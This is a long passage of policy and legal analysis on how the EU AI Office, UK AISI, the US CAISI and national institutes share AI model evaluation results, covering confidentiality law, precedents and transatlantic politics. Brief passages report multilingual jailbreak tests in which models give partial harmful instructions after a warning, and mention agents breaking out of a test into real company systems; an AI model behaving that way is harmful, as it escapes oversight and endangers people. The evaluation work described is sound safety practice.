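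The European Commission's implementing regulation keeps confidential information and correspondence from "other competent authorities" out of the file that a developer can see. It isn't clear whether this covers a foreign institute with no role in enforcing the AI Act. Even if it does, the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. UK AISI therefore couldn't promise Norvane that its results would stay private unless the Commission had first agreed to limits on their use.

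Norvane might respond by giving UK AISI less access next time, and other developers might do the same. Helping the AI Office once would then make the institute's own work harder for years. This risk is an inference from the rules and the institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill. There is no public example of a developer withdrawing access for this reason.

Some of the same information can reach the AI Office through the developer. If UK AISI finds a serious weakness, it will normally tell Norvane. The Code of Practice then requires Norvane to update its model report if the finding seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. This lets the AI Office learn of the problem without UK AISI breaking its promise or sharing the information directly. It works only if Norvane has signed the Code and updates the report honestly.

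Institutes can share more easily with each other, because neither is likely to fine developers. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding under which their institutes will exchange information on the capabilities of advanced models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists risks and testing practices. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. These aims are broad enough to include unpublished results, though sharing a developer's secrets would presumably depend on what the developer had agreed to.

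### Waivers in merger control

Competition authorities faced a similar problem with mergers. When two large companies want to merge, they often need approval from the European Commission and from American authorities, which review the same deal under different laws. Each authority receives confidential documents that would help the others, but secrecy laws generally prevent them from sharing those documents.

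The Commission signed a cooperation agreement with the US government in 1991. The Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the Commission had lacked the power to conclude it, and the Council approved it in 1995. The agreement helped the competition authorities coordinate, but it didn't override the laws protecting companies' secrets. The authorities therefore came to rely on waivers, in which merging companies allow them to discuss and exchange confidential information about the deal. Each authority must still keep the information from everyone else.

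In 2002 the two sides published joint best practices for merger reviews, which encouraged such waivers. A year earlier the Commission had blocked General Electric's plan to buy Honeywell, which the American authorities were willing to allow. The two sides revised the practices in 2011. The published routine therefore came about a decade after the first agreement, though a company can sign an individual waiver within days.

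Merging companies sign confidentiality waivers voluntarily because they need permission and want it quickly. They also want to avoid one authority telling them to sell a factory while the other tells them to keep it.

An AI developer has much less reason to sign a waiver. The AI Act doesn't require approval for a new model, so Norvane wouldn't get to market any faster by letting the AI Office talk to UK AISI. It might still sign to avoid repeating the same tests for two governments, or to show customers it has nothing to hide. It would be more likely to sign if the waiver covered one model, named the people who could see the report and limited what the Commission could do with UK AISI's findings.

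Governments can eventually agree to share confidential information without waivers. An EU–Swiss agreement that took effect in December 2014 lets the two competition authorities exchange some confidential information without the companies' consent, subject to limits on its use. Those authorities enforce similar competition laws, whereas UK AISI and the AI Office do different jobs, so the agreement is a less useful precedent for them than an ordinary waiver.

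### Confidentiality commitments for medicines

The EMA evaluates medicines for the EU, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them in the United States. In September 2003, the EU and the FDA agreed on confidentiality arrangements that let them exchange unpublished information on the medicines they were assessing. They later extended these arrangements and made them indefinite in 2010.

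The arrangements at first let the FDA share confidential business information but not trade secrets. Its reports on drug factory inspections often contained trade secrets, which it had to remove before sending the reports to Europe. In 2012 Congress changed the law so that the FDA could share trade secrets with foreign governments able to protect them. In August 2017, almost 14 years after the first arrangements, the Commission, the EMA and the FDA signed a new commitment that covered full inspection reports.

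Both sides gained a great deal from this, because many factories supply both Europe and America, and inspecting each one twice wastes the time of scarce inspectors. A separate agreement to recognise each other's inspections gave them a strong practical reason to exchange full reports. The agencies also had long experience of each other's work, so each knew what the other would do with a report. Companies that wanted to sell medicines in both markets had to deal with both agencies anyway.

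These commitments resemble the arrangements Article 78(5) describes, with a regulator on each side and a written promise of secrecy between them. For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be an arrangement between the AI Office and a ministry abroad that enforces an AI law. An arrangement with CAISI would lack a second regulator, and Congress might also have to authorise CAISI to send trade secrets abroad. The process needn't take 14 years for AI, since officials could copy much of the medicines text, but building the trust that made the medicines agencies willing to use that text would take longer than copying it.

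### Existing arrangements for AI models

No public arrangement yet appears to let the AI Office exchange developers' confidential information about AI models with a foreign government. The closest is the arrangement with Singapore. EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety* presents it as the beginning of cooperation, but the arrangement's published summary doesn't mention such information. The Commission may have made an arrangement privately, but it would have little reason to hide the existence of one meant to reassure developers.

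*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers closer cooperation between the AI Office and UK AISI, analysing their work using four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. These levels are helpful for thinking about Article 78 because the two bodies don't need the same relationship for everything. They could collaborate on designing a test for cyber-attacks, which needn't involve any developer's secrets. They could coordinate the timing of their tests if the developer agreed. The present law would often keep them separate when handling unpublished results on a particular model.

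An arrangement with the British government could therefore start with published methods and invented test data, and add waivers for individual models later. The AI Office and UK AISI could use a standard waiver form, as competition authorities do, so that a developer's lawyers wouldn't have to negotiate new terms for each model. The form would have to state whether the Commission could use UK AISI's results as evidence for a fine, since a developer is unlikely to sign without knowing that.

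## EU–US cooperation and conflict over AI evaluation

The EU and the United States began working together on AI evaluation in 2022, before the AI Office or the US institute existed. Most of this work didn't require developers' confidential information, so confidentiality rules were not the main obstacle. Politics became an obstacle in 2025, when the new US administration told its institute to guard against foreign regulation. The AI Office and the institute don't appear to have conducted a bilateral test of a model, either before or after that change.

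### The Joint Roadmap of 2022

According to Omaar's *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, American and European officials formed the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy. Ministers had met six times by April 2024, but the council couldn't make law. In *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, Jeanmaire (2023) considered the council an important place to coordinate AI policy but thought its non-binding nature limited its impact.

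The Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) contains its main plan for AI. The AI Act was then only a proposal, and NIST was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI. The Roadmap set up three groups of experts, to work on:

- shared definitions of terms such as "risk", "bias" and "robustness";
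- international standards, and a public online collection of methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is;
- existing and new risks, including a tracker based partly on incidents, and tests that both sides could use.

Laboratories need shared definitions to compare their results. Suppose a European laboratory calls a model robust if it copes with spelling mistakes, while an American one also requires it to withstand deliberate attacks. The two laboratories could test the same model and report opposite results.

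The Roadmap also recognised that a test score means little unless the tester knows how people will use the system. A program that spots 95% of tumours might be a useful second opinion for a radiologist but a poor replacement for one.

The council left open whether testing should be compulsory. The two sides acknowledged that they might disagree about who should assess risks and how far to rely on voluntary measures, and agreed that the shared collection of methods would not restrict either side's regulation. When officials from DG CONNECT and NIST presented the Roadmap at a 2023 event for companies and other interested groups, they said that each side would keep full autonomy and that the council would not write standards itself, according to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023).

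Some Europeans doubted that the technical work could stay separate from the law. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that the EU–US Trade and Technology Council might pre-empt lawmakers by defining important concepts before the AI Act took effect. If the experts defined "bias" too narrowly, for example, they might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. The paper argued that elected legislators should define such terms. The concern was reasonable, since a definition from a technical glossary can easily end up in a standard and then in a law.

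Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022) reports that other critics thought the two sides weren't doing enough to make sure AI protects democracy and human rights.

The experts produced the list of terms, and by April 2024 they had published an updated version with definitions that both sides accepted. But the ministers' statement that month, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (White House, 2024), mentions no finished collection of methods, risk tracker or joint test of a model, and still treats the Roadmap as work in progress.

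### Leuven and the technical dialogue of July 2024

The ministers issued that statement at their meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. Both sides now had a body that could work on evaluations. The leaders of the AI Office and the US institute had briefed each other on their mandates, and they committed to a dialogue in which their scientists would exchange information on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends.

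Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission executive vice-president, expected the dialogue to lead to "something much more tangible", according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). Science|Business reported that the two bodies would work together on tools to evaluate models, which goes a little further than the exchange of information promised in the statement.

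Days earlier, the United States had made a more ambitious agreement with the United Kingdom, also covered by Science|Business, to develop safety tests for advanced AI together. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As far as is publicly known, the EU's dialogue with the United States led to nothing comparable.

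The AI Office and the US institute held their dialogue at the Department of Commerce in Washington on 11 July 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) records that the directors of the two bodies, Lucilla Sioli and Elizabeth Kelly, led the technical discussion. It concentrated on three topics:

- watermarking and other ways to identify content that AI has generated;
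- the computing infrastructure that governments provide;
- AI for the public good, in particular for modelling the weather.

The guests included experts from the American weather agency and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and academics and civil society groups joined the session on watermarking. Both bodies expressed interest in promoting watermarking tools and exchanging more research on the risks of AI-generated content. They also repeated their aim of building an international network, which governments launched that November.

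NIST mentions no joint test of a model, and none of the three topics required one. A test of an unreleased model would have been difficult to arrange, because the US institute did not sign its first access agreements with developers until the following month and the AI Act had not yet entered into force. The two bodies could have tested a public model, but they were new and may have preferred to start with something easy.

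Leuven appears to have been the council's last ministerial meeting, so when a new US administration took office in January 2025, the technical work had produced a list of terms and some useful contacts, but little that would have been hard to abandon.

### The change of course in 2025

US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip in office. He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI Summit* (2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

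VOA quotes Vance as saying that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". His examples came mainly from laws other than the AI Act. He attacked the "massive regulations" of the Digital Services Act and complained that the EU's privacy rules imposed endless compliance costs on smaller companies. The AI Act's obligations for AI models had not yet taken effect, so he couldn't point to their effects.

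Four months later, the administration made opposing foreign regulation part of the US institute's mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced the institute's new name, CAISI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The U.S. Department of Commerce's statement gives CAISI six tasks. Five concern guidelines, voluntary agreements, evaluations and coordination within the US government. The sixth is to represent US interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies and working "to ensure US dominance of international AI standards". In the Roadmap, the EU and the US had planned to lead work on these standards together.

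The statement doesn't name the EU or forbid CAISI to work with foreign regulators. But NIST kept the sixth task after the launch. In March 2026 it still listed among CAISI's focus areas the aim to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" (NIST, 2026). The task also remained after the centre's latest change of name, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The two sides returned to technology in the trade deal that President Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, negotiated in the summer of 2025. Under the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the United States generally caps its tariffs on European goods at 15%, unless its standard tariff is higher. Both sides commit to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirms it will not introduce network usage fees, which would make large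 online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic.

The statement doesn't define an unjustified barrier, so an American negotiator could argue that the AI Act is one, and a European negotiator could reply that a safety law is justified. The EU promised in the statement to address American concerns about several other EU laws that American companies disliked, including those on deforestation and on carbon charges for imports, but the text doesn't mention the AI Act.

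The statement covers AI chips but not model evaluation. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of chips from American companies and to work towards security requirements in line with US ones, so that the technology doesn't leak to "destinations of concern". The statement is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) notes, so the EU could not rely on it to prevent new tariffs if the two sides later fell out over digital rules.

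### The Google fine and American threats

The EU and the US clashed in July 2026, when the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The fine did not concern AI models, but the Commission was about to gain the power to fine their developers too.

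Fines under the AI Act could be much larger. The maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, is more than €9 billion, about ten times the July fine. The Commission would presumably impose far less for a first infringement. Still, officials preparing such a fine now have to expect a reaction against European exports unrelated to AI, such as cars. A national regulator rarely faces such pressure over a single company.

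In a letter before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations urged the Commission not to be deterred, arguing that the system's credibility depends on the Commission using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic despite Trump's warning. But a request for information places little burden on a company. We can infer almost nothing about whether the threat worked from the absence of a fine by early December, because the Commission was unlikely to have finished a case by then. A better test will come if the Commission finds a clear infringement by an American developer and has to decide on a penalty.

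### Do the EU's rules treat American companies unfairly?

The United States argues that the EU's rules burden American companies most and help their rivals. The AI Act doesn't mention nationality, but American companies develop most of the models subject to its heaviest duties. Of the seven large developers that signed all or part of the Code of Practice, only Mistral is European.

Fines also depend on worldwide turnover, including sales unconnected to Europe. Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer with a turnover of €20 billion, earns €4 billion of it in the EU. The maximum fine of €600 million is 3% of its total turnover but 15% of its European turnover. Training a second model just for Europe would be very expensive, so Norvane may have to follow EU rules when designing a model it also sells in America.

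American officials worry most about China as a rival. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and argued that slowing down would give China the lead, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. He was responding to American executives who had called for slower development, not criticising the AI Act, but the same concern applies to any rule that delays a release. The concern would be more serious if Chinese companies could ignore the rule. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, and the Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a Chinese company with few assets in Europe.

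The European reply is that the same rules bind every company that sells in the EU. The AI Office sent its August requests to Chinese as well as American companies. Mistral must also comply, and it had joined other European companies in asking for the Act to be delayed, which suggests that the Act does not protect them from American competition. The EU can defend basing fines on worldwide turnover by arguing that a global company might treat smaller fines as a business expense.

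At a conference described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen also rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed, arguing that well-designed rules build the trust innovation depends on. Her argument is plausible where hospitals or banks hesitate to buy AI they can't check, but less convincing where a company's customers already buy everything it can supply.

The charge of discrimination is weak, because the Act's threshold depends on computing power and applies wherever a developer is based. The complaint about costs is stronger, since equal rules can still mainly affect the companies that lead a market. Whether those costs are excessive depends on what the AI Office asks for. The US government would struggle to call a test for cyber-attack capabilities unnecessary when it is seeking early access to models for the same purpose under its own June 2026 order.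 It could more easily object to demands for long documents that don't help anyone judge a model's risks.

The US government's conduct also suggests that it objects more to foreign control of AI than to government control in general. Its export controls in June 2026 affected Anthropic more abruptly than any AI Act procedure could, and cut European users off from the company's newest models.

### The search for an international agreement

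The Commission responded to those controls by offering to cooperate. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives that Europe and the United States "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. She argued that both sides would benefit if their citizens and companies could use the best models safely.

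Von der Leyen also praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and compared testing AI with testing aircraft before they fly, as the Croatian site tportal's *Von der Leyen* reports. She pointed out that the EU and the United States lead the world in aviation safety. The comparison supports testing before release, but in aviation both sides have a regulator that can ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas CAISI can't stop a developer from releasing a model.

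France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, then proposed a more practical step, a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

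An anonymous White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried that it would create unnecessary bureaucracy. These objections may be sincere, since a new group could duplicate the international network of evaluators, and "sharing information on incidents" could mean anything from a monthly phone call to handing over a company's logs. But the United States could have proposed a narrower group or clearer terms. Its request to wait suggests that it wanted to settle its own policy first.

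The official also pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House-led group that has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, according to TechRadar. Trump announced it in early October, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. On 20 October, France settled for a summary in its own name. The summary mentioned closer coordination and a possible high-level group but didn't commit the other countries. France planned to return to the talks in December.

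That autumn, Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international rules but promised to keep seeking an agreement. The EU had also backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU hoped that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make an agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres had contributed to the Democrats' win.

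Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Agreeing on such rules through Congress would be difficult because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, the president still conducts negotiations with other countries, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could more realistically change the work of American agencies, for instance by giving CAISI more money or a statutory mandate, but Trump could veto the bill.

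EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. By then they may know what the Super Intelligence Force recommends. If it favours international testing, the French proposal could return in some form. Otherwise, the EU will probably have to start with the countries that are already willing.

### Can the technical work continue?

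The last direct contact between the AI Office and the US institute with a detailed public record appears to be the dialogue of July 2024. Their staff may well have spoken since, privately or at international meetings. But the American side has become harder to work with, for practical as well as political reasons. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless as it is drawn closer* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no leader. CNA relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it around April. The AI Office might therefore not know who in Washington could agree to a joint test.

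CAISI's mandate creates a deeper problem, because a good test can have legal consequences in Europe. The Roadmap noted in 2022 that evaluations could serve as compliance tests. Under the AI Act, benchmarks can also help decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

Suppose Norvane is an American company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. CAISI and the AI Office then jointly develop a cyber-attack benchmark, and Norvane's model does as well on it as models far above the threshold. The Commission could use the result to designate the model as posing systemic risk. CAISI would then have helped the EU extend its heaviest duties to an American company, which CAISI's political superiors might consider contrary to its job.

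The same benchmark could also help American companies. A developer above the threshold could use a low score to argue that its model isn't dangerous enough for those duties. A shared test could also save companies from preparing different evidence for two governments. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against regulation that is "burdensome and unnecessary", so its staff could argue that making European tests more accurate and less repetitive is part of their job. If CAISI doesn't take part, the AI Office will write its tests with others, and American experts will have less influence over them.

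Such cooperation is therefore possible under the present mandate, but it depends on how the administration interprets it. The task comes from a commerce secretary's statement, so a later secretary could presumably drop it easily. Until then, the AI Office has reason to be careful about relying on CAISI for work the Office can't do itself, since the White House could end the arrangement at any time, for example in response to a fine.

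Cooperation would be easiest to start with a model that neither side has to protect. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. The AI Office could download the same model, repeat CAISI's tests and compare the results. Neither body would need a developer's permission or have to reveal an American company's secrets, and evaluating foreign models is one of CAISI's tasks.

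The AI Office would have to be careful how it used the results. CAISI studies Chinese models partly to track competition between the US and China, while the AI Office has to apply the same law to every developer. If the AI Office tested only Chinese models with CAISI and then acted on the findings, Z.ai could complain of unfair treatment, as American companies do now.

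## The European Union and its member states in the International Network

The AI Office has already tested models with foreign institutes, but only as part of a larger group. It belongs to the Network, the international group of government AI evaluators, along with UK AISI, CAISI and the institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea. France also belongs through its own institute, so two of the Network's ten members are from the EU.

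### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for the Network dates from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The leaders had only announced that they wanted a network, although the Atlantic Council describes the statement as establishing the Network.

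The Network's founding documents left room for a regulator. The Seoul Declaration, to which the Seoul Statement of Intent is an annex, supports safety institutes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies" (text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs website). When the members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, it described itself as a group of institutes and "government mandated offices", which covers the AI Office (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The Commission had no enforcement powers over developers at the time.

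The EU adopted the Seoul statement with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was a founding member of the network, but Germany and Italy were not, so France was the only EU member state to join the European Commission as a founder.

The lack of a German or Italian institute is not enough to explain this, because France didn't have one at the launch either. It opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) ten weeks later.

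Membership commits members to little. The mission statement qualifies each of its plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members "may" run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, in line with their mandates, so a member that kept every result to itself would not break any promise. This vagueness probably made it easier for the AI Office to join, since it did not have to promise to share information that EU law might require it to keep secret.

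### A new name and a British coordinator

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same, including the United States, which had been the first chair.

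The members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and record what happened during a test.

The guidance is voluntary, but it could gain some legal weight in Europe. The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation for systemic-risk models, and the Commission could cite a document agreed by the members' experts as evidence of what that means. A developer that ignored the document in its testing would then have to explain why its own methods were as good.

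Three members published papers on open questions alongside the guidance. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold details that could help someone cause harm, such as test questions on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

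### The joint tests

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in several languages |
| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity |
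| Vancouver, July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | A mix of open and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyber-attacks |

The first was a trial run to find out whether laboratories in different countries would get the same results from the same test. Korea AISI identifies the model as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and lists three well-known benchmarks, none of which tests for dangerous abilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said the main lesson was that small differences in method can have a large impact. Two governments could therefore disagree about a model's abilities merely because they set up the test differently.

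*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests in the second exercise much more fully. The tests started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The participants translated these into nine other languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan independently repeated some of them. Another AI model then classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

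Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results, both in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese and in languages with less training data, such as Kiswahili. Reviewers found more than 80% of one model's answers acceptable and more than 60% of the other's. Both models performed worst on jailbreaks and best on requests to violate intellectual property. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic judge can easily misclassify such an answer as a refusal, which is one reason Vij and colleagues still want people to check the results.

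They treat these figures as indications only, because they used a single run per language and had few reviewers. The exercise is also less useful to the AI Office because only two of its ten languages, English and French, are among the EU's 24 official languages.

The AI Office had a larger part in the third exercise, as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It could evidently run this kind of test a year before it gained the power to demand one. The exercise again focused more on methods than on results, and again showed that small changes in test design can significantly affect the outcome.

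France and the AI Office both took part in the second and third exercises, but the United States did not. The title page of the third report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), names nine of the ten members, as does the report on the second exercise. The US government changed in January 2025, between the first and second exercises, but neither report explains the US absence.

None of the exercises seems to have required confidential access. The first two used open-weight models, which anyone could download, and the third used tasks from public benchmarks. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about whether institutes will share confidential information with an enforcer. They also all took place before the Commission could fine developers.

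Even a test of a public model can raise the question. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which of their two models did worse. The AI Office took part, so it may well know, and one of the two comes from Mistral, which it now supervises. The Network's mission statement contains no rule against using a joint result in an investigation. Such a rule would hardly matter in this case, because the AI Office could download the model and repeat the test, but it would matter a great deal if the members ever tested an unreleased model together.

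### Who speaks for Europe

Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the Commission represents the EU abroad, except in foreign and security policy. Article 88 of the AI Act also gives it exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, so a French or German authority can't fine a developer for testing its model badly. But Article 4(2) of the treaty leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act doesn't affect the states' powers in this area (Article 2).

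The same test can fall within the responsibilities of both the Commission and a member state. If a model can break into an electricity company's computers, the Commission will treat that ability as a systemic risk that the developer has to reduce. The French government won't need the Commission's permission to study the same ability as a threat to French power stations.

National governments can't take over the Commission's job by citing national security. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on phone and internet records, that invoking national security doesn't by itself exempt a state from EU law. A French law that fined developers for weak safeguards would probably fail, even if the government called it a national security measure.

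Member states also have less freedom to make treaties than informal arrangements. Once the EU has common rules on a subject, only the EU can conclude a binding agreement that might affect those rules. Germany, for example, couldn't sign a treaty with the United States that promised American developers lighter duties. A memorandum between the German and American institutes on how to test models would be much easier to defend, because it wouldn't change anyone's duties.

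Member states must also cooperate sincerely with the EU, and this duty can restrict what they do in international bodies. In 2010 the Court ruled against Sweden because it had proposed alone to add a chemical to an international treaty on pollutants, when the EU's common strategy was not to do so yet. France has more freedom to act in the Network because members don't vote on binding rules there. Its position would be weaker if the Network began to set standards and France publicly supported one that the EU had decided to oppose.

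### Non-binding agreements and the AI Office

The Commission's power to sign international texts is also limited, even when the texts aren't legally binding. The leading case is *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), which concerned a Swiss contribution, agreed in 2006, to projects in the EU's newer and poorer member states. When Croatia joined in 2013, the Commission negotiated and signed an addendum that extended the contribution to Croatia. The Council, in which the member states' ministers sit, sued because it hadn't approved the final text.

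In July 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign. The Court reasoned that deciding whether to sign such an agreement means weighing the EU's interests in its relations with another country, which is a matter of policy. The treaty gives policy-making to the Council, and the Commission's right to represent the EU abroad doesn't extend to setting EU policy. The Council's authorisation of the negotiations wasn't enough, because ministers can't know at that stage exactly what the final text will contain. The Court kept the decision's effects in place until a new one could replace it, so Croatia didn't lose the money.

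An earlier case, decided in 2004, was closer to the AI Office's work. France challenged guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had agreed with the United States. The Court ruled against France but warned that the Commission doesn't have the power to make an agreement just because it is non-binding.

If the AI Office wants to sign a memorandum with UK AISI, the 2016 ruling applies to it as part of the Commission. If the memorandum only covers comparing published test methods, the Commission can argue that it is carrying out a task the AI Act already gives it, not making new policy. Commission departments regularly sign administrative arrangements with foreign counterparts on a similar basis, including the one with Singapore. But the Court did not clearly exempt technical agreements, so the argument isn't certain to succeed.

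The Commission would take a greater risk if it signed a memorandum on its own that promised not to use British test results as evidence for a fine. That promise would trade some enforcement for better information and a closer relationship with Britain, which is the kind of choice the Court reserved for the Council. A promise to share developers' secrets would probably carry the same risk, and it would also have to meet the conditions in Article 78.

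Asking the Council to approve the memorandum would take time, but approval normally requires only a qualified majority, so no single government could block it. Council approval could also make the promise more credible to developers, since a later Commission would find it awkward to abandon something the member states had endorsed. Governments might use the opportunity to make their own demands. France, for instance, could ask for INESIA to receive whatever the British sent to Brussels.

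### INESIA and AISI Deutschland

INESIA opened on 31 January 2025 to protect national security and build public trust in AI. It isn't a new agency so much as a partnership of four existing ones, which LNE (2025), one of the four, lists:

- ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital services;
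- LNE, the national testing laboratory, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

The office that coordinates French defence and security policy for the prime minister helps to direct INESIA, which can therefore work on questions largely outside the AI Office's reach. INESIA could use secret knowledge of how French networks are defended to judge whether a model would breach them, or advise the army on which model to buy. The Commission has no role in such a purchase because the AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

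Germany started later, when its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute that would quickly test new models and advise the government. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted "experts at world level", and the government based the institute partly on UK AISI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The institute, called AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin at the end of August.

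dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* explains how two existing authorities share the work. The cybersecurity agency, BSI, deals with security, meaning attacks on AI systems and their misuse. The network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, deals with safety, meaning unintended errors, such as a medical AI that overlooks a tumour. Agents that break out of a test and enter a real company's computers fit both descriptions, and the two authorities will presumably have to investigate such cases together.

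This arrangement gives Germany a small version of the AI Office's problem. The government also plans to make the Bundesnetzagentur the main authority for enforcing the AI Act in Germany, though not its rules for general-purpose models. But suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, lets AISI Deutschland test its model and also sells software based on it for sorting job applications. The Bundesnetzagentur might learn of a flaw from the voluntary test and later have to supervise the software. Norvane would want to know whether the officials who learn of the flaw may tell those who supervise the software.

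### Can a member state get access that the EU lacks?

Nothing in the AI Act appears to forbid a member state from testing a model with the developer's permission. The Commission's exclusive powers cover supervision and enforcement, and such testing is neither. Norvane could give France's INESIA a model a month before its release and give the AI Office nothing until launch day. France could then warn its hospitals about a danger that the Commission didn't know about.

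The Commission might argue that sincere cooperation obliges France to pass on what it learned. France could answer with Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. That argument would be stronger for a secret assessment of French power stations than for a general finding that a safeguard doesn't work.

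A simpler solution would be for INESIA to insist, before testing, on terms that let Norvane include the French findings in its model report. The AI Office would then receive the findings from Norvane, and France wouldn't have to decide whether to inform on a company that had trusted it.

National bodies are legally free to negotiate with developers, but that helps little if a developer sees no reason to agree. They have not obviously done better than the EU. The BSI, for instance, had secured only talks about Mythos by April 2026, and the Network's published work doesn't show that France has had confidential access to a model.

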